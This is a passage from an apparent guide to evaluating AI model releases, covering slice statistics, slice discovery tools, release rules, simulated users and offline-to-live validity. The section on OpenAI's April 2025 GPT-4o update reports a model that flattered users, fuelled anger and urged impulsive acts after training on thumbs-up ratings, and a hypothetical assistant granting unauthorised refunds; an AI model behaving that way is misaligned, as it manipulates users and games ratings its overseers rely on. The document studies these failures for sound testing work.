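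For groups of up to 25 people, the estimates were much closer to the truth than the raw results. Two simpler shrinkage methods, including empirical Bayes, did about as well overall, though structured regression tended to be best for the small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. This helps, but only modestly, since a 20% reduction would narrow an interval as wide as version B's in Portuguese from 26 points to 21.

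Herlihy and colleagues also caution against treating a lack of visible differences as proof of equality. They found no detectable variation between groups in how often the model missed patients who later returned to hospital, but the intervals were so wide that they could conclude only that they had too little data. Their findings on speech recordings also depended on the unit of analysis. When they counted 4,282 recordings separately, the results suggested that some combinations of race and gender had error rates beyond what each characteristic explained. When they averaged the recordings of each of the 105 speakers, that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects of race and gender remained.

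### When shrinkage hides a failure

Clinical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a drug works for every kind of patient. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 1,202-patient trial of a lymphoma drug. They measured the effect as a hazard ratio, where values below 1 favour the new drug. Among low-risk patients, the raw estimate was 1.17, which suggests harm, but every shrinkage method they tried gave an estimate between 0.68 and 0.89, which suggests benefit. The interval around the raw estimate ran from 0.63 to 2.19, so the trial can't show whether the drug helps or harms these patients.

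In one set of simulated trials, the drug helped patients overall but did nothing for a subgroup with 30% of the patients. Shrinkage correctly identified this subgroup as the worst in 63–67% of simulations, compared with 51% for raw estimates, because it discounted tiny subgroups that looked bad by chance. But it also made the subgroup look better than it was. With the strongest shrinkage, the typical estimate was a hazard ratio of about 0.79 when the true value was 1, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 73% of simulations.

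A team can therefore use shrunken estimates to decide which slices to investigate first, but it shouldn't use them to pass a slice whose raw result fails. If the invented retailer required at least 70% in every language, Portuguese would fail on its raw result of 60% but pass on its shrunken estimate of 73%.

The method assumes that nothing known in advance sets one slice apart from the others. This is often reasonable for days of the week, but not for languages, since a model's training data may contain far less Portuguese than English. Wolbers and colleagues allow analysts to leave a subgroup unshrunk when they have a strong reason to expect it to differ. A large gap can also be a warning. With the numbers assumed above, a slice of 50 tickets should almost never land 30 points below the average, so the assumption probably doesn't hold for the Portuguese slice. Wolbers and colleagues recommend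 showing shrunken estimates beside the raw ones.

### Testing many slices

Each additional slice adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team tests eight slices at the usual 5% threshold and nothing is wrong with any of them, the chance that at least one looks bad is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, assuming the tests are independent. With 20 slices it is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, as in the earlier comparison of four models. For three languages the threshold becomes 0.0167, so the Portuguese loss, at 0.013, is still significant. For ten slices it becomes 0.005, and the loss is no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it is designed to limit the share of flagged slices that are false alarms, instead of the chance of having any. For ten slices, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with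 1/10 of 5%, the second with 2/10 of 5%, and so on, then flags everything up to the last one that falls below its limit. If the four smallest p-values were 0.002, 0.008, 0.013 and 0.09, Bonferroni would flag only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg would flag the first three.

Both corrections make it easier to miss a real failure, which is often the worse mistake in a release decision. The retailer should therefore plan only a few slices and treat any other slice that looks bad as a possible failure that needs checking.

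Suppose a tester notices in the results that version B failed seven of the eight tickets about gift cards. The team should set those eight aside, since they prompted the suspicion. It should then draw new gift-card tickets at random from last month's traffic and run both versions on them. If B is 30 points worse than A on such tickets, 40 new ones will usually be enough to show it. Because this is a single comparison, planned in advance and run on new tickets, it needs no correction for the slices the tester looked at before.

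### Software that searches for weak slices

Someone noticed the gift-card problem by chance. Slice discovery software searches automatically for groups with such problems. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, an early example for data arranged in columns. Slice Finder defines a slice by one or more conditions, such as "country is Germany and gender is male", and compares the model's errors inside the slice with its errors everywhere else. It reports a slice only if the difference is both statistically significant and large compared with the normal spread of the errors.

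Slice Finder tries single conditions first and adds another condition only to slices where it hasn't found a problem. This favours large groups that people can easily understand. On US census data, it found that a model for predicting income made larger errors for people with doctorates than for the overall population. To compare two versions of a model, a team can run the same search on the difference between their errors.

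The search can involve thousands of tests, and nobody knows in advance how many, so Slice Finder controls false alarms with a method called alpha-investing. It starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses part of it on each test, and adds to it whenever a test finds a significant slice. Because the order of the tests matters, the program begins with the large, simple slices, which are expected to reveal real problems.

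*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022), developed at Google, extended the approach to datasets too large for one computer. On the same kind of census data, an exhaustive search computed 63,861 slices and returned 303 as significant at a threshold of 1%, after dropping those contained in other significant slices. With so many tests, a few hundred slices would pass that threshold even if the model did equally well for everyone. The count is therefore poor evidence that the model has 303 weak spots, and a team would have to confirm the important ones on new data.

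Both programs need data that is already divided into columns, and support tickets mostly aren't. Later tools convert each image or text into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar numbers, and then look for clusters with many errors. A person still has to work out what the examples in each cluster have in common.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that last step. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and ran two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its errors. The tools produced 40 slices, and the researchers added 20 random groups of errors for comparison. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of these 60 groups, without knowing where they came from, and described the kind of photograph on which the model did badly.

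The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

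Only Domino was significantly better than a random selection of errors. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions would have led a team to fix something the system wasn't especially bad at.

The students couldn't judge whether a description was correct by how well it fitted the photographs they were shown. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all the descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools look for errors. A tool might collect 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out many others that the model got right. The same could happen with tickets, so a slice full of failed gift-card tickets doesn't show that B usually fails them.

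Three students described each of the tools' slices. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices, and all different for 30%. The retailer could therefore ask several people to describe a suspicious group separately, then test each description on new tickets.

Newer tools often write the description themselves, which removes the disagreement between people, but someone still has to check the result. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, look for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They found such differences even between models with almost the same overall scores, a situation a team faces when choosing between two similar versions. A language model named the groups and then reviewed its own labels, but Tjuatja and Neubig still had to correct some by hand and discard others. *CB-SLICE* (2026) raises the related objection that a separate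 model used to explain the tested model's decisions has no access to the reasons for them and may be inaccurate or biased.

Studies of these tools often don't measure whether users end up with true beliefs. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion, including how useful the slices seemed. That is encouraging for the design, but Johnson's students found the tools' slices easier to describe than random errors, yet many of their descriptions were wrong.

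A person can also guide the search for slices. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), software selects individual examples, and a person says whether each belongs to the slice being learned. On a collection of online comments, the software identified one kind of comment with 86% accuracy after as few as 250 answers, 2% of those available. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, were easier to learn than slices based on how readers had reacted. All these slices had already been labelled, so the experiment shows how few answers the software needs to learn a known slice, but not how well it finds an unsuspected one.

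*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test cases by which models fail them. With 2,664 tasks and 18 models, this produced 25 clusters, most of which mixed tasks from different benchmarks. Fifty tasks spread over the clusters revealed a new model's relative weaknesses better than 50 random tasks did, but with 100 tasks, spreading them over the original benchmarks worked about as well. In a separate set of conversations, one cluster of ten cases seemed to be hard for two families of models but not for a third. Saban treats this as a hypothesis for a larger test, and any result from a slice that small should be treated the same way.

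The most useful development for a release team is software that tests its own explanations of failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) takes a failure, proposes what triggered it, and writes new tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, the data or the output format. If the agent fails these too, the explanation becomes more credible. Across 22 agent configurations and 10 benchmarks, it collected 1,244 explained failures and wrote 536 descriptions of failure patterns. The retailer could do the same by hand, writing new gift-card tickets that vary the product and the language. This would show whether gift cards cause failures. To estimate how often gift-card tickets fail in practice, the retailer could use a random sample of real ones.

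The retailer can also test the search by randomly reassigning the passes and failures among the tickets and running the software again. Any weak slices the software reports this time are false alarms, and if it reports about as many as before, the original list is little evidence of real weaknesses. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on calibrating such searches with decoys, states that "a plausible error pattern is not automatically a reportable finding."

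### Release rules for each slice

A release rule for a slice can set a floor, which is the lowest pass rate the team will accept, or a maximum loss compared with the current version. Either one alone can allow a large drop. If the rule sets only a maximum loss of 3 points, the pass rate for Portuguese could fall from 80% to 71% over three releases without breaking it. A floor of 75% alone would allow English to fall from 90% to 76% in one release.

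The invented retailer has already set a maximum loss of 3 points in any language. To apply it, the team runs the non-inferiority test described earlier on each language, using 95% intervals:

| Language | Change from A to B, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.8 to +5.1 | Passes |
| Spanish | −5.5 to +5.5 | Undecided |
| Portuguese | −33 to −5 | Fails |

Portuguese fails because its whole interval lies below −3 points. Both versions passed 126 of the 150 Spanish tickets, but 150 tickets are too few to rule out a loss of more than 3 points, so the retailer should report Spanish as undecided rather than as a pass.

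The team can similarly require the lower end of the interval to be above a floor. With 50 tickets, even version A's 80% in Portuguese wouldn't show that it meets a floor of 75%, because its interval starts at 67%. With 300 tickets, the same 80% (240 passes) would be just enough.

When every slice has to pass, the team doesn't need to tighten the threshold to account for the number of slices. A version that truly loses more than 3 points in Portuguese has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the Portuguese test, however well it does in the other languages. But a good version now has several chances to fail. If a version as good as A has an 80% chance of passing in each of three languages, it has about a 51% chance of passing in all three. To raise that to 80%, the retailer would need roughly 1,400 tickets in each language, assuming the versions disagree on about a tenth of them.

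*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for testing a system after a change: the test fails if performance falls below a threshold in any slice. Testing every slice in full after every edit takes many runs, so the software runs a few representative cases from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. On software repair tasks, checking slices in this order found the degraded ones sooner than checking them in random order. The ranking can help a team decide what to test first during development, but the final version still needs the full test.

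The simplest solution for Spanish is to test more tickets. If the versions are equally good, testing about 930 tickets would give the retailer an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss. It receives 15,000 Spanish tickets a month, and testing the extra 780 would cost about €2,100. The retailer shouldn't widen the limit to 6 points after seeing the interval, but it could set a wider limit for the next release if it can justify one by what customers would accept.

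More testing in Portuguese would only measure the damage more precisely. The retailer can fix version B and test it on new tickets, or release B for English and keep version A for the other two languages. A split release would bring most of the benefit immediately, but the team would have to maintain both versions and test the step that routes tickets between them. If the law protects a group, the retailer may not be allowed to give that group worse service, even temporarily.

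Some slices will always be too small to give a reliable pass rate. If 2% of Portuguese tickets ask for large refunds, there are only about 100 a month, and even one wrong payment may be unacceptable. The team can rely on the payment-step tests described earlier, block the release if any of them fails, and have a Portuguese speaker check each of these replies before it goes out. The checked replies then become test cases for the next version.

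## Failures that appeared only with real users

A version can meet every release criterion and still fail once people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described such a case in enough detail for readers to work out which tests missed the faults and why.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

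OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked at length with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage.

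The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the positive results, despite the testers' vague concerns.

OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, but no release evaluation measured it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, hadn't yet become part of the release process. The invented retailer would have the same gap if its policy forbade the assistant to promise delivery dates but none of its graders checked for such promises.

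The A/B test did more harm than good. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes this probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. If a model has learned a fault because it earns good ratings, a test that counts those ratings will tend to score the fault as an improvement. Suppose the retailer's version B started granting refunds that the policy doesn't allow. Customers would rate it higher and write again less often, so B would probably win an A/B test on those measures, and the team would see the problem only in the payment records.

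OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release evaluations. It also decided that faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B results are good. Testers' unease will sometimes be unfounded, so a team needs a way to check it. The team could ask testers for the replies that bothered them, write a grading rule that separates these from ordinary replies, and run both versions of the model on a few hundred new cases. That might delay a release by a few days.

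### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all of them in the software and instructions around the model:

| Change | In force | Purpose | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | A trade-off that users valued differently |
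| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster resumption | An untested state, and staff on a different build |
| A limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Less wordiness | A narrow suite |

Claude Code's effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default.

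The offline results may have accurately shown what the change made worse and what it improved, but they didn't show which mattered more to users. The complaints aren't a reliable measure of that either, since people who liked the faster replies had little reason to write in, and those who stayed on medium may have been content or may never have noticed the setting. The retailer's 20-second limit for a draft depends on a similar judgement about what matters more to users. The team could check it by giving some customers quick replies and others slower, fuller ones, then asking how satisfied they were.

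The second fault came from a change to how Claude Code handles old reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit. It also stores a processed copy of the conversation for a while, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. That copy has expired by the time a session has been idle for an hour, so the next request will be slow anyway. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point, so that the program had less text to send. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. Claude continued working without its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the program from reusing the stored copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their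 usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and many staff were using a build meant for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment on message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. Even tests of the public build missed it, because an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

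The length limit was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit. Anthropic gives no margin of error, though a similar drop on two models is less likely to be chance than a drop on one. It also doesn't explain whether the original test suite had the wrong tasks or too few of them. A small suite could easily have missed a loss of this size.

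The three changes reached different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The retailer could make such problems easier to distinguish by recording three things with every ticket: the build, the settings, and whether the customer came back after a pause. It could then slice complaints by those fields, as it already slices test results by language.

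### The same question from different accounts

Most offline tests give the model no information about the person asking. Chat products often do, because they store facts about users or draw on users' search history. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, starting a new chat for each one. They also sent the prompts directly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any history.

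On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies the user might like, answers varied more between real accounts than between repeated offline runs. The model included Tesla in 93% of its lists of companies offline but 35% in users' accounts, and Patagonia in 91% offline but 37% in users' accounts. Users may want recommendations to vary this way, but answers also varied more on two multiple-choice questions from a college medicine test, where only one answer is right. On one, the model gave all four options across users' accounts, including some it never gave offline.

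Wang and colleagues also imitated personalisation without real users. They ran 514 questions from the same benchmark, giving the model a made-up profile for each of ten simulated users and an unrelated conversation from WildChat for each of ten others. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with added conversations gave at least one answer that hadn't appeared in ten plain runs. Ten more plain runs would also have produced some new answers, so personalisation doesn't account for all of these. Gemini's scores are clearer evidence, because every simulated user's score was below the lowest score from a plain run.

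The field results need some caution, partly because the models were small and are now old. The researchers chose the benchmark questions because the answers to them already varied offline, so a typical question would probably show a smaller effect. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, often because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account or found it slow. The chat products may also add their own instructions and tools, so personalisation may not explain all the differences.

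The retailer's assistant has access to a customer's earlier orders and messages, so its test accounts shouldn't all be empty. If the owner of the cracked kettle had returned two other kettles that spring, version B might refund the wrong one or treat the customer as suspicious when the policy gives no reason to. The team can copy the kettle case into accounts with no other orders, with ten other orders, and with an earlier dispute, then check that B makes the same decision in each.

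### When the model knows and the user doesn't find out

A tool can also fail because people don't manage to get the information it could give them. In the best-known example, Bean and colleagues found a gap between how language models performed alone and how members of the public performed when using them. Their data show where the information was lost.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website.

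| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group matters more for a release decision than the models' own scores, because it shows whether the tool helps at all. Comparing people using the models with the models alone shows how much gets lost in conversation. Here, people who used the tool were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming the condition.

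Some information was lost before the model replied. In conversations with participants, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate with the full text. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out important details, and only seven of those users supplied them later. In two other conversations, users described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

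Participants were also only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct.

Doctors fill in the missing details by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis. A test that gives a model the complete scenario leaves out much of this work.

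Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues used the models between August and October 2024, several generations ago. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but they would also score higher alone, so it's hard to guess whether the gap has narrowed. No replication with current models seems to have been published. A Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compares members of the public who use DeepSeek with others who use a search engine. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as finished, but its results don't appear to be public yet.

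People with medical training seem to get more from such tools. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease, the figures were 85% and 0%. The trial was small, and almost all the students had used language models before.

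Results for doctors are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an early trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a later one in which it improved their decisions about patients' care but slowed them down. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Reviews of many such studies find that AI helps on average with some kinds of diagnosis, though results vary widely between studies.

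These results don't support a general rule about whether people improve or weaken a system, so the retailer has to test its own staff and system together. It could give staff 200 invented refund requests, half with version B's summary and half with only the order record, and count how many wrong payments they approve. Testing B without the staff wouldn't show whether its summaries make them faster but lead them to approve wrong amounts.

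### What simulated users add, and where they differ from people

Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o acting as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices were also much more uniform than people's, and for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

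The simulation did not reliably show which scenarios were difficult for people, as it could have if it had been too optimistic by a steady amount. There was no detectable relationship between how well simulated patients and people did at naming conditions in the same scenario, although each model's estimate rests on only ten scenarios. The relationship was weak for choosing what to do.

Customer service is closer to the retailer's problem. In the comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* kept the agent the same throughout, so any difference in success came from the customers. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and as many as 77.8% with simulated customers. The way GPT-4o played the customer suggests why:

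| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number in the first message. A person might write only that they need help with a return, so the agent has to find out the rest. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers politely tried another approach.

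Even if the agent succeeded about as often with a simulator as with real people, that wouldn't prove the simulator is realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than it did with real people, but apparently because the models followed their instructions poorly. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling a simulator to behave more like a person made some of its habits more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

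People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic grader. When the grader marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it successful 70.6% of the time. They judged 33% of the conversations it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both people and the grader can be wrong, so the retailer should ask test customers whether the assistant solved their problem, compare their answers with the payment records, and read the conversations where the two conflict.

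Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated and real customers in a smaller set of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Averaged over all the tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people in the United States and 50% of the time in the simulated runs that the researchers had used to choose the tasks. The difference was modest because the opposite errors on moderate and hard tasks, mentioned earlier, partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with only 39% of people on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, but with 31% on tasks where it had failed all five. Some of the improvement on the tasks it had always failed probably comes from how the researchers selected them, since an agent that failed a task five times partly through bad luck would do better on a rerun with any kind of customer.

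The average also hid a large gap between dialect groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though this age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. A standard simulated customer has no dialect or age, so a test that used only standard simulated customers could not have revealed these gaps.

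The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the customer had usually misunderstood something or left out part of the request. A team that worked only from simulated failures might therefore improve how accurately the agent follows instructions, when its real customers need help making their requests clear.

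Simulated customers are still useful because a team can rerun the same thousand conversations overnight after every change, including the later turns that a replay of recorded messages can't reach. Simulators may also rank systems correctly even when the success rates are too high. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users' rankings of AI assistants agreed strongly with people's rankings on mathematics tutoring and document writing. Those tasks are narrow, and the simulators worked from user profiles, so the retailer can't assume the rankings would agree as strongly for refunds.

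*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check that the ranking holds. If simulated customers made version B look 14 points better than it is with people, about 160 simulated conversations and 160 with people would usually be enough to detect the difference. The people should include Portuguese speakers, and the team should keep the conversations it uses to improve the simulator separate from those it uses to test it. Even then, paid volunteers acting out a complaint have less at stake than a customer who has lost €40.

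### Would better offline tests have been enough?

Better tests could have caught at least one of these failures before release. Anthropic found the loss caused by Claude Code's length limit by running a broader test suite that was already possible to run at that point, and it now runs such a suite for every change to the tool's standing instructions.

An offline test could also have caught the caching fault. A test program can set its clock forward by an hour, resume the session, take three more turns and check that the reasoning from the first is still there. Anthropic already knew that sessions go idle, because idle sessions were the reason for the change. The harder part was testing the build that customers had, without other experiments hiding the bug. Better code review might have helped too. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related repositories,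 while Opus 4.6 didn't. But Anthropic already knew which code to examine, and it doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on ordinary changes.

Sycophancy, the failure in GPT-4o, is fairly easy to test offline once someone has named it. To test a retailer's assistant, a simulated customer could insist that the return period is 60 days when it is 30, and the grader would check whether the assistant gives in. But a test suite measures only the properties someone thought to include. Before the release, expert testers came closest to noticing the sycophancy, while users in the A/B test liked the model. OpenAI therefore needed to give more weight to human judgement, but not necessarily to test the model with more users.

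Some differences between tests and use come from how testers write their questions, and a team can correct those without recruiting anyone. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five recent models on how urgently patients needed care. When the researchers replaced exam-style prompts with messages like those a patient might write, the models' combined score rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. An artificial test can therefore understate how well a system would perform with realistic wording.

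The change to the default effort was different, because no answer key can show how long people are willing to wait for a better result. Anthropic had to learn that from users, although it could have asked a small group first. The study by Bean and colleagues also needed people, because there is no reliable way to simulate which of the model's suggestions a worried person will believe. A team could now write test cases with incomplete opening messages, based on what the participants typed, but it would still have to test the improved version with people again.

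Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. Once the retailer has repaired version B's Portuguese replies, it could do the same by giving B to 5% of its customers for two weeks. That would cover about 2,500 tickets. Only about 125 of them would be in Portuguese, so staff could read every one.

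## Whether a better test score predicts a better outcome for users

A live trial that gives version B to 5% of customers takes two weeks, and those customers get worse service if B is a mistake. The invented retailer could skip the trial if it knew that changes that do well offline also do well with customers. According to Schultzberg, before a team releases a change on offline results alone, it needs both an accurate judge and a record of past changes, each with an offline result and an A/B result.

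Suppose the retailer's model judge agrees with staff about every single reply. Four earlier changes to the assistant had these invented results, in percentage points:

| Change | Correct replies, offline | Tickets resolved, live |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the policy in full | +3 | −0.4 |
| Handles partial deliveries | +3 | +0.5 |
| Asks for a missing order number | +1 | +0.4 |
| Warns about delays | +1 | −0.3 |

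The judge made no mistakes, yet the changes that gained 3 points offline did no better live, on average, than those that gained 1 point. Perhaps customers stopped reading when a reply quoted the whole policy. The retailer couldn't tell from this record whether the next 3-point gain would help customers.

### Four kinds of validity

People who call an evaluation valid may be making any of four claims:

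| Level | What has to agree | What the retailer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge and people, on single replies | The judge can tell a good reply from a bad one |
| Cross-system | Scores and people's preferences, across different models | The test can help shortlist models |
| Unit | Scores and outcomes, for users within one experiment | That change affected customers only through what the score measures |
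| Trial | Gains in score and gains in outcome, across many past changes | An offline gain helps predict what the next change will do |

A release decision concerns the effect of one change, so the test needs trial-level validity, meaning that a change's effect on the test score predicts its effect on user outcomes. Agreement between scores and outcomes across systems is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a test can separate a strong model from a weak one and still be useless for judging a new line in the prompt.

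Evidence about individual users isn't enough either, as Schultzberg proves with a constructed example. Applied to the retailer, suppose the judge scores thoroughness and every change makes replies more thorough. In half the changes the extra text is tracking information, which helps customers, and in the other half it is legal wording, which makes them give up. Within each experiment, thoroughness accounts for the change's whole effect on customers. But if a team knows only how much more thorough the next version is, that version is as likely to harm customers as to help them. Gains in score can also predict outcomes across changes even when individual users' scores don't explain their outcomes. Most offline tests can't provide evidence about individual users, because they score replies to old tickets while the live results come from other customers.

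### From past changes to a release rule

The team first collects past changes of the same kind, each with an offline gain and an A/B result. It then estimates how closely the true offline and A/B gains are related, after allowing for noise in both measurements. It uses that relationship to calculate the risk that a new change with a given offline gain will not improve the outcome for users.

The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in live effects that a straight line based on the offline effects would explain:

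r² = covariance² / (variance of offline effects × variance of live effects)

Noise makes this figure too low. If the offline test and the A/B test use separate data, their random errors leave the covariance about the same, but they add to both variances. Schultzberg's illustration is a support assistant whose true offline effects have a variance of 4 and whose true live effects have a variance of 0.09, with a covariance of 0.465. The offline test has a standard error of 1 point and the A/B test 0.3 points, which adds 1 to the first variance and 0.09 to the second:

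true effects: r² = 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

measured effects: r² = 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

A team that calculated a correlation of 0.24 might abandon a useful test. But it knows its standard errors, so it can subtract the variance due to noise from both variances and recover the correlation of 0.6.

The new change's offline gain, x, is noisy too, and the prediction has to allow for that. If true effects and errors follow bell curves, the change's live effect also follows one, with:

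mean = average live effect + (covariance / A) × (x − average offline effect)

variance = variance of true live effects − covariance² / A

Here A is the variance of the true offline effects plus the squared standard error of the new measurement, or 4 + 1 = 5. In the illustration, the average past change gained 0.5 points offline and 0.05 live, so the predicted live effect has a mean of 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5) and a standard deviation of 0.216. The risk that the change doesn't help is the probability that this effect is zero or less.

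Version B gained 1.4 points on the retailer's 1,000 tickets, with a standard error close to 1 point. If the retailer's past changes had followed the pattern in the illustration, B's predicted live gain would be 0.13 points, with a 27% risk of no gain. That risk falls to 10% at an offline gain of 2.94 points. At an offline loss of more than 3.02 points, the chance that the change would have helped is under 10%. A team that accepts a 10% risk would therefore release changes that gain more than 2.94 points offline, reject those that lose more than 3.02 and run an A/B test on the rest. It would release 14% of changes, reject 6% and test 80%. Only 4.9% of the released changes would fail to improve the live outcome, because the risk keeps falling as the offline gain rises above 2.94 points.

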